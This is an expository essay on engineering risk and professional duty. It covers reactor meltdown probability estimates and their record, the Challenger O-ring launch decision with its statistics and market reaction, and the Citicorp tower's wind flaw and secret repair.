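Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two emergency pumps stand ready, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails on one demand in 100. If their failures are independent, the yearly chance of a melt is

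0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million. Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. Each pump still fails on one demand in 100, so testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. But both now fail together on 0.00108 of demands, 0.001 because of the shared mistake and 0.00008 by coincidence, and the sum becomes

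0.001 × 0.00108 = 0.00000108

or about one in 925,000. Over 10 million reactor-years, the pipe would burst 10,000 times, with these results:

| After the pipe bursts | Failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pumps work | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Only one pump works | 198 | 178 |
| Neither works and the core melts | 1 | 11 |

If failures were independent, a third pump would make a meltdown 100 times rarer. If the maintenance mistake disabled all three pumps, the third would only reduce the number of meltdowns from 11 to 10. An analyst who ignores shared causes can therefore make the estimated risk almost arbitrarily small by adding backups. Such a shared failure had already occurred at a reactor in West Germany, where a single defect disabled the shutdown relays.

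### The 1975 estimate

In 1972 the AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the first full assessment of this kind, which took 60 people three years. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's work as regulator, and it published their report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400.

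Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and thought the true figure might be up to five times higher or lower. They expected most melts to kill nobody. They expected 100 reactors to cause an accident that killed 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same rate they expected for meteors.

The AEC had wanted reassurance. James Ramey, one of its commissioners, said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. The casualty figures were low, but the core-melt probability was 50 times the one in a million that regulators had assumed. That probability is more believable because it went against the sponsor's interest. According to Wellock, the team was also surprised to find that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that designers had planned for.

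The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge how much risk was acceptable, which kept their epistemic authority separate from any authority to decide. However, their summary compared reactors with plane crashes and hurricanes, and readers could easily take that comparison as showing whether the risk was acceptable. The summary also presented well-measured risks and calculated ones as if they were equally certain.

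### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints in Congress that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, but could not give a better number.

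Lewis and colleagues gave the example of control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion tries. If one failure in 100 disabled all three, they would fail together once in a million tries. The team took the geometric mean of these two estimates, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times as likely. There was no good reason to prefer either kind of average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

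They also objected that the team had examined two reactors and applied the results to 98 more. One of the two had an automatic pump control that made a meltdown after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, and many of the other 98 lacked it. And they doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) similarly objects that later plant studies assume reactor vessels never fail, although brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close, and that they assume fewer human errors than plants record.

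Science Applications, Inc., an engineering contractor, compared the nuclear industry's own reviews with Lewis's in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*. It calculated that the 1975 study's results were at most four times too optimistic and most likely 12 times too pessimistic, but that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. So even the study's supporters agreed that its results were less precise than stated.

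In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. On 28 March, cooling pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape while the controls indicated that it had closed. The operators eventually shut off the main cooling pumps, and part of the core melted.

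The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had warned about. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving such accidents enough attention. The Rasmussen team's claims about how reactors fail had therefore held up well, and the accident also fitted their prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. Damage payments came to about $71 million in current dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service.

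### The estimate against the record

One accident could not show whether melts happen once in 20,000 reactor-years or once in 2,000. There is more to go on now. The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) counts about 20,200 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2024. With 415 reactors operating, the number given by the German safety organisation GRS, the total by the end of 2026 is about 21,000. If the 1975 figure held everywhere, the expected number of melts would be

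m = 21,000 / 20,000 = 1.05

The record has five, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. (This leaves out several smaller fuel melts, mostly in early reactors of unusual design.) If melts are rare and independent, the chance of exactly n of them follows the Poisson formula:

P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

Adding up the terms from five upwards gives the chance of at least five meltdowns. But the meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami cut power to all three reactors. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total from five to three.

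| | Five melts | Three accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | 0.4% | 9% |
| Rate in the record | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 7,000 |

Three is the better count for the formula, and a result with a 9 per cent chance is only mild evidence against the estimate. Five is the better count for people who want to know how many cores are likely to melt. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compared calculated and actual accidents in 2012 and likewise found three to five core-damage events, where a calculated rate of one in 10,000 predicted about one.

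Even five melts fall just within the team's stated range, which had an upper limit of one in 4,000. The record suggests that the central estimate was too low and supports Lewis and colleagues' view of the uncertainty.

Defenders of the study answer that it covered two American designs and was never meant to apply worldwide. That is a good reason to exclude Chernobyl, a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building. American reactors have had one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22 per cent, so the American record fits the estimate. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, said in a 2015 lecture quoted by Bartel that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". Fukushima is harder to exclude, because its reactors were General Electric boiling-water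 designs closely related to the one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania that Rasmussen's team had studied. The coastline was different, but a flood that disables all the backup power is the kind of shared cause of failure whose probability the team had struggled to calculate.

The other reply is that reactors have changed. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their figure to the reactors of the year 2000 because they expected later designs to be safer. Owners made many improvements after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and no power reactor has melted down since 2011. But that is only about 6,500 reactor-years. Even if meltdowns still happened at a rate of one per 4,200 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that period would be about one in five. Reactors may well be safer now, but the accident record is too short to show it.

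### Can anyone test for one in a million?

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that tests cannot establish the extreme reliability that reactors and airliners need. Part of the difficulty is how long the tests would take. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years would require about 60,000 reactor-years without one. With 415 reactors, that would take about 145 years. Showing that they happen less than once in a million reactor-years would take more than 7,000 years, and the reactors being tested would no longer be in use by then.

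Engineers can test pumps and valves much faster than whole reactors. But Downer argues that they must then judge whether the tests are enough like a real accident, and whether they have thought of all the ways the parts could interact. These judgments depend on the same understanding of the reactor that the tests are meant to check. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the Lewis review, raised a similar doubt in a 1978 footnote, where he questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

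Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable, and argues that their makers achieved this by changing designs slowly and learning from crashes over a vast number of flights. The nuclear industry has far fewer reactors to learn from, and the public would not tolerate as many meltdowns as there have been crashes. His *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes how experts explain an accident away by saying that the design was different, that somebody broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the fault. Any of these explanations may be true, as the one given for Chernobyl is. But someone who always accepts them will never let an accident count against a risk estimate.

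One answer to Downer is that a risk assessment can be useful even if its final number is wrong. Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem contributed most to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactors they studied. The owners of the affected reactors dealt with it without needing to know whether the overall chance was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method mostly to rank dangers and to set limits on them where data were poor.

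Analysts can also learn from near misses, which are far more common than meltdowns. In the two-pump example, they could count burst pipes and failed pumps, and check how often both pumps had been out of order at the same time. This would catch the maintenance mistake, but not a sequence of failures leading to a meltdown that nobody had imagined.

A third answer is that a reactor does not need to be nearly perfect if a strong building can contain the damage when the reactor fails. Engineers relied on this until 1966, when they realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through its containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that from then on they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about. The containment at Three Mile Island prevented a large release of radioactive material, which the containment at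 Fukushima failed to do.

Downer's argument is therefore strong against any claim to have established an accident probability like one in a million, but much weaker against using risk assessment to decide which valve to fix first. Insurers need the probability itself. The $60 million of cover they offered in 1957 is worth about $700 million today, so the $500 million they now offer is less in real terms, after half a century of risk assessments and some 21,000 reactor-years of operation. They may not want to risk more than that on one site, however unlikely an accident is.

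## The Challenger launch decision

The engineers who built the space shuttle's booster rockets had more evidence than the reactor engineers, who had to estimate the chance of an accident that hardly anyone had seen. Ships recovered the spent boosters from the sea after almost every flight, and engineers took them apart to inspect the seals. By January 1986 they had seals from 23 flights to compare, and several engineers thought that a launch in cold weather could kill the crew. On 28 January NASA, the US space agency, launched the shuttle Challenger with its seals at about 31°F (−1°C), far colder than on any earlier flight. A seal in one booster failed, Challenger broke apart, and all seven people on board died.

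### What the engineers knew about the seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, won the contract in 1973 mainly because its bid was the lowest. NASA's evaluators had ranked its design last of four, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

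A 1977 test showed that the booster joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had expected them to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it mattered a great deal. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". At this stage, engineers at NASA, the customer, understood the danger better than those at Thiokol, the builder. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA then listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and a few months later it waived its rule requiring a backup.

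The first clear sign that cold made the seals perform worse came in January 1985, after a launch with the seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then ran bench tests in which it squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and drew the plates apart, roughly as ignition would. In a real booster, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the rubber sprang back and stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

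In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the company risked a catastrophe with "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but the team struggled to get help from the rest of the company.

Thiokol was meanwhile telling NASA that the shuttle could keep flying. At a briefing at NASA headquarters that August, the company described the seals as critical but said the flights were safe. In December Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project for Thiokol, asked NASA to mark the seal problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The Commission asked one of McDonald's engineers why he had recommended this, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The request had come from Marshall. Anyone relying on the company's official statements would have learned little about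 Boisjoly's fears.

### The evening of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and at 8.45 that evening they presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from testimony.

Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The ring would move into place more slowly, and hot gas would erode it in the meantime. He had flight damage and bench tests to support this claim about the mechanism. When NASA asked him to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was taking them "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring, and Boisjoly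 replied that the flight at 53°F had left much more. Lund then recommended that NASA not launch with the seals below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. He said NASA might have to wait until April to launch under it.

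NASA's side also had some technical arguments. In two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed in time, though in a test fixture, not a real joint. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Even McDonald, who was in Florida and argued against launching, could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure. But he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the bottom of the motor's supposed qualification range. He doubted that every part of the motor met even that limit.

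Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and gave up when they saw that the managers were not listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 o'clock Thiokol told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

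The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. But the engineers were arguing against their employer's interest in pleasing NASA, while the managers' new recommendation served that interest. The original recommendation therefore deserved more weight than the new one on the third of the four questions.

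### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that on the evening before the Challenger launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. Robert Kehoe had put the same burden of proof on the critics of leaded petrol, but they were asking an industry to give up a product, while Thiokol's engineers were only asking NASA to wait for warmer weather.

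They could not have met that burden. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the boosters' joints held even on the flight that killed the crew, so anyone who claimed to have proved that all the joints would fail in the cold would have been wrong.

Boisjoly did not think that knowing the seals best gave him the right to decide. He told the Commission that managers may listen to an engineer and then choose differently. He had warned his employer and, by telephone, his customer, which is most of what engineering codes require of someone in his position. Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, but only its managers could use it, and they chose not to.

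The people with formal authority over the launch never heard the objection. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of it. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Hindsight may have shaped that statement, but it fits what Hardy said before the disaster. The astronauts' office did not know how weak the joint was either. Its chief, John Young, called it "the secret seal". General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, told Mulloy that after two hours of arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

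### The flights left out of the comparison

The managers did look at temperature that evening, but they compared only the flights on which the seals had suffered damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights were the missing evidence, because nearly all of them had been warm. The Commission counted damage to these joints on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. One of the 20 lost its boosters at sea, so engineers had inspected 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

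(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) = 0.004

or about 1 in 250.

Ring damage was more common in the cold even among the 15 flights whose joints Thiokol had tested for leaks at a higher pressure. The rings were damaged on all four cold flights and on only two of the 11 warm ones. The chance of the four coldest flights all having damage by coincidence is about 1 in 90. The higher pressure, which Thiokol used from early 1984, blew holes in the protective putty and let more hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, so without this comparison the pressure might account for their damage.

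Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, did a fuller analysis in 1989, which a University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data. They fitted a logistic regression to the 23 flights before Challenger. This method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·T

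Here p is the chance of damage, T is the temperature, and a and b are the values that best fit the flight data. They then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. The estimated chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would therefore have reduced the risk to seven people by about 11 percentage points, an expected saving of about 0.8 lives.

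The estimate for 31°F is very uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. But the engineers cited that same uncertainty when they argued for staying above 53°F. The statisticians also knew which part had failed, while the people on the call before the launch had to choose among many possible worries.

A 13 per cent chance of disaster also means that the launch would probably have succeeded, so even an engineer with the whole analysis could not have proved that the joint would fail. If Thiokol had still had to show that the launch was safe, the same analysis would have been more than enough to stop it. As in Rudner's example of the drug and the belt buckles, how much evidence was enough depended on how serious a mistake would be.

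Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, has blamed the engineers for failing to present the risk convincingly. The software designer Tog goes further in *From Tog on Software Design*, saying that one of Tufte's charts would have saved the astronauts. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues, 1996) replies that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to find the cause of the 1985 damage and had not received it. The engineers had also warned their managers and NASA that further flights could be catastrophic, and the paper argues that they had done what their profession required.

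Tufte has a point about the chart. The objection that most weakened Boisjoly's case was that a warm flight had also had damage, and a list of all the flights would have answered it. The engineers had the temperatures and inspection results for that list. Tog's claim is much harder to believe, because Thiokol's managers had heard a clear warning from their own experts and overruled it. Still, Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the engineers only needed to keep Lund on their side, not persuade NASA, and a better chart might have done that.

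### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Boisjoly had no estimate of the risk of failure for one cold launch, but people at NASA had estimated the risk for shuttle flights in general. Feynman compared their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

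Before the accident, NASA assessed the safety of the shuttle as a whole qualitatively, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. The managers had not calculated their estimate from the failure rates of parts, as Rasmussen's team had done for reactors. Officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might reduce the failure rate of a mature rocket to a little below 1 in 100, but the shuttle had two boosters that could fail.

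The people closest to a part sometimes estimated a lower risk than some others did. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a failure of the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, so the adviser may have been too pessimistic.

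NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that the estimate for flights around the time of Challenger was about 1 in 10. The table shows how likely the actual losses would have been under each estimate, if every flight carried the same risk.

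| Chance of loss per flight | At least one loss in the first 25 flights | At least two losses in 135 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.025% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 (Hamlin, early flights only) | 93% | not applicable |

Management's estimate is impossible to defend. The engineers' estimate fits the overall record fairly well, but if Hamlin is right about the early flights, their risk was ten times what the engineers estimated. Hamlin's model has the benefit of hindsight, since it includes what NASA learned from both accidents. And if the early risk was 1 in 10, NASA had only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss, as it did.

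The managers who cited those 24 flights were relying on weak evidence. If every flight had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Hamlin found that the shuttle hardly became safer over its first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers.

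A detailed risk assessment just before Challenger would have helped, but not enough. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that it would have put the risk at about 1 in 50, only a fifth of the true level, because analysts did not yet appreciate how dangerous the seals and falling debris were. Of two earlier analyses of the shuttle, one gave 1 in 35 and the other between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

### Did managers silence the engineers?

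In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the decision to launch was a mistake and not misconduct. In her account, engineers and managers had together come to regard the damaged seals as normal over several years. She had set out to study how managers break rules, but she told Times Higher Education that what had looked like violations were consistent with NASA's own rules. Her account differs from the usual story, in which engineers knew the truth and managers under pressure silenced them.

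She called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something wrong, study it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. After the shuttle returns safely, they compare any new damage with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how each repair seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

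The Commission's evidence shows how the standard slipped. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches eroded, so NASA kept flying on a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. In response, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches, but he waived it for every later flight.

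On the night before the launch, the managers' final argument was that the rings could take three times the worst erosion seen in those joints. Feynman objected to calling this a safety factor. If a new bridge is designed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the design has already failed.

Vaughan's account explains why Thiokol's engineers helped to write reassuring briefings until a few months before the disaster. It fits the evening of 27 January less well. Boisjoly had already written in July that flying without fear of failure was a mistake, and that night he and Thompson argued until their managers stopped listening. The managers let them speak but made the decision without them. The philosopher Robert Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, complains that Vaughan makes the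 disaster look inevitable and its participants look like cogs. The testimony supports him at least about that night, when Lund had recommended against launching and could have kept to his recommendation.

If Vaughan is right about the years before the launch, looking for dishonesty would not have protected anyone, because most of the people who called the seals acceptable believed they were. To recognize the danger, an outsider would have had to compare the damage with the original design, using records that NASA had but the public did not.

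### What the stock market knew

Investors had a financial reason to find out about the seals, and the information was not completely secret, since Thiokol had asked for help with its O-rings at a meeting of automotive engineers three months before the launch. But Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found no sign that the problem had affected the company's share price. The shares had not moved unusually on earlier launch days, and analysts at one brokerage were recommending the company the day before the crash.

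Challenger exploded at 11.39 in the morning. By 11.52, so many people wanted to sell shares in Thiokol, one of the shuttle's four main contractors, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. The other three contractors' shares also fell, but later recovered most of their losses. Thiokol's ended the day down 11.86 per cent, more than six times their usual daily movement. The next day's New York Times reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which another company had made. The Commission took more than four months to officially blame Thiokol's seals.

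Thiokol depended more on NASA than the other companies did, so any threat to the shuttle programme would have hurt it more. Its larger fall in share price therefore may not show that investors had identified it as the company at fault. To adjust for this dependence, the last column of the table divides each company's fall by the proportion of its sales that went to NASA.

| Company | Work on the shuttle | Fall on the day | Share of sales to NASA | Fall per point of NASA sales |
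| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | Boosters | 11.86% | 18.23% | 0.65 |
| Martin Marietta | Fuel tank | 3.25% | 10.95% | 0.30 |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 2.14% | 8.53% | 0.25 |
| Rockwell | Orbiter and main engines | 2.48% | 11.86% | 0.21 |

If Thiokol had fallen as much relative to its NASA sales as the other three did, it would have lost about 4.6 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent that Maloney and Mulherin estimate. That leaves more than 7 points unexplained. Dependence on NASA could explain the whole fall only if a dollar of Thiokol's NASA sales was worth about two and a half times as much to its shareholders as a dollar of the others'. That is possible, since sales figures do not measure profits, but it is a large assumption.

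So traders probably suspected Thiokol in particular, but they need not have known it was responsible. A random guess among four companies would be right one time in four, and a rocket booster was a reasonable suspect given how often rockets fail. Maloney and Mulherin checked whether insiders might have brought the information to the market. They found no reported insider trades that day, although lower-level staff did not have to report theirs. Everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the crash and the trading halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses in total.

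Thiokol's shareholders lost about $200 million that day. Maloney and Mulherin compare this with what the disaster later cost the company:

| Later cost to Thiokol | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Settlements with the astronauts' families | $7 million |
| Payment forfeited to NASA | $10 million |
| Profit given up on $409 million of repair work | about $40 million |
| Profit lost by not bidding for a $1.5 billion contract | about $150 million |
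| Total | about $207 million |

The match depends on an assumed profit rate of 10 per cent for the two largest items. At 5 per cent the total would be about $112 million, and at 15 per cent about $303 million. Several analysts thought at the time that the market had overreacted. At all three rates, though, most of the cost was lost business with NASA, and the settlements for the deaths were a small part.

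Thiokol's share price would have given little warning of the danger to the crew even if the market had been perfectly informed. If investors had known the night before the launch that it had a 13 per cent chance of costing Thiokol $200 million, the expected loss would have been $26 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the company's value of some $1.7 billion. Thiokol's shares typically moved by about 1.9 per cent in a day, so a 1.5 per cent fall would have looked like ordinary trading.

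## Professional duty: the Citicorp tower and missile defence software

In the summer of 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a strong diagonal wind could knock down the Citicorp tower, an occupied skyscraper he had designed in midtown Manhattan. He could not order a repair himself, just as Roger Boisjoly later could not stop the Challenger launch, but the people he told could order one and did so within days.

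### The fault in the tower

A church owned one corner of the site, so LeMessurier stood the 59-storey Citicorp tower on four tall columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal braces carried the force of the wind to these columns. He specified welded joints for the braces, but the contractor, Bethlehem Steel, thought welds were needlessly strong and proposed cheaper bolts. LeMessurier's New York office agreed in 1974. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the story public, LeMessurier said he learned of the change only in May 1978.

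A month later a student phoned LeMessurier to say that his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. Lee DeCarolis, in *Citicorp Building*, writes that he was the caller and that he knew nothing about diagonal winds or bolts. A book review in the construction magazine ENR, *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, gives more credit to another student, Diane Hartley, who never spoke to LeMessurier. LeMessurier defended his columns, but the call gave him the idea of calculating, for a class he taught, how well the braces would withstand wind blowing at a corner. The city's building code had required calculations only for wind blowing straight at a face.

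He found that a diagonal wind would raise the tension in half the braces by 40 per cent. For the bolts it was much worse, because the weight of the building presses the joints together and cancels part of the wind's pull:

load on the bolts = tension from the wind − compression from the weight

Suppose a face wind produces 100 units of tension and the building's weight produces 75 units of compression. The bolts carry the difference, 25 units. If the tension rises to 140 and the compression stays the same, the bolts carry 65 units, which is 160 per cent more. LeMessurier calculated the same percentage increase for the tower. His staff had also classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, which exempted them from the usual safety factor.

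On 26 July he took his figures to Alan Davenport, a leading expert on wind whose laboratory in Canada had tested a model of the tower. Davenport's team told him that vibration could push the stresses higher still. LeMessurier then checked each joint and decided that the weakest was on the thirtieth floor, and that the building would fall if it broke. He used weather records to estimate the chance of a storm strong enough to break it at 1 in 16 each year. A 410-ton concrete block near the roof, called a tuned mass damper, reduced the swaying and lowered the chance to 1 in 55. (ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025) gives 1 in 50.) But the damper ran on electricity, which a storm might cut off.

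An annual probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^50 over 50 years. The last two rows use what LeMessurier and his colleagues thought the tower could withstand as the repairs went on.

| State of the tower | Yearly chance of a storm that destroys it | Chance over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bolted joints, damper off | 1 in 16 | 96% |
| Bolted joints, damper working | 1 in 55 | 60% |
| Worst joints welded, damper working | at most 1 in 200 | at most 22% |
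| All repairs finished, damper off | at most 1 in 700 | at most 7% |

### Whom he told

LeMessurier thought about saying nothing. Only Davenport understood the full implications, and LeMessurier was sure Davenport would keep quiet. On 31 July he consulted the architect's lawyer, who advised him to speak to his liability insurer before telling Citicorp. Someone at the insurer warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. The insurer's lawyers brought in Leslie Robertson, who had worked on the structure of the World Trade Center. Robertson agreed that the problem was very serious if the figures were right, and he refused to count the damper as a safety device.

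On 2 August LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, explained the problem to John Reed, Citicorp's executive vice-president, who had trained as an engineer, and then to Walter Wriston, its chairman. By the next day they had a plan to weld two-inch steel plates over more than 200 joints. On 8 August LeMessurier told everything to the city's acting building commissioner and nine other officials, who praised his candour.

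Carpenters opened the walls each evening, welders worked from eight at night until four in the morning, and cleaners came in before the office staff. The Red Cross, the police and the mayor's office planned an evacuation. It covered 156 city blocks, according to the architect Kremer in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*. The work was still unfinished on 1 September, when Hurricane Ella was heading for New York, but the hurricane turned out to sea. The welders finished in October.

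Citicorp had a strong financial reason to act. The tower had cost $175 million, so by LeMessurier's figures the bank could expect to lose $3.2 million a year from the building alone with the damper working, and $10.9 million without it. Repair estimates ranged from $4.3 million to more than $8 million, so the repair would pay for itself within about three years, even without counting the lives at risk. Citicorp wanted the repair as soon as it believed LeMessurier, so he did not have to overrule a market choice.

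LeMessurier's own firm had weaker incentives. Its insurer paid Citicorp $2 million, less than half of the lower estimate for the repairs, and a collapse would have cost far more than a firm of engineers could pay. LeMessurier also expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke, so his warning is about as strong an example as there is of someone speaking against their own interest.

### What the tenants heard

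Citicorp gave the people in the building a different account. On 8 August its bank put out a press release announcing some extra welding and reporting that the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". Citicorp attributed the work to a finding by Davenport's laboratory that winds might be slightly stronger than it had predicted in 1973, a cover story LeMessurier had supplied. The building commissioner, who knew the truth, gave reporters the same explanation. A newspaper strike began just as a New York Times reporter was trying to reach LeMessurier, and the public learned nothing more for 17 years.

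LeMessurier later told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", because there was no reason to terrify people. In his favour, a public warning would not have sped up the welding, and forecasters can usually predict a hurricane days ahead. But Robertson worried about a tornado, which would have given almost no notice. An office worker who knew the odds might have chosen to spend August somewhere else. LeMessurier knew the odds best, but that gave him no special standing to decide whether the tenants should accept them.

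The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) rules on invented cases, one of which, *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, closely resembles Citicorp. The board commended the engineer for reporting the fault promptly but ruled that both he and the city engineer were wrong to go along with the secrecy. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but not that it justified leaving thousands of people in danger for months with only an untested evacuation plan.

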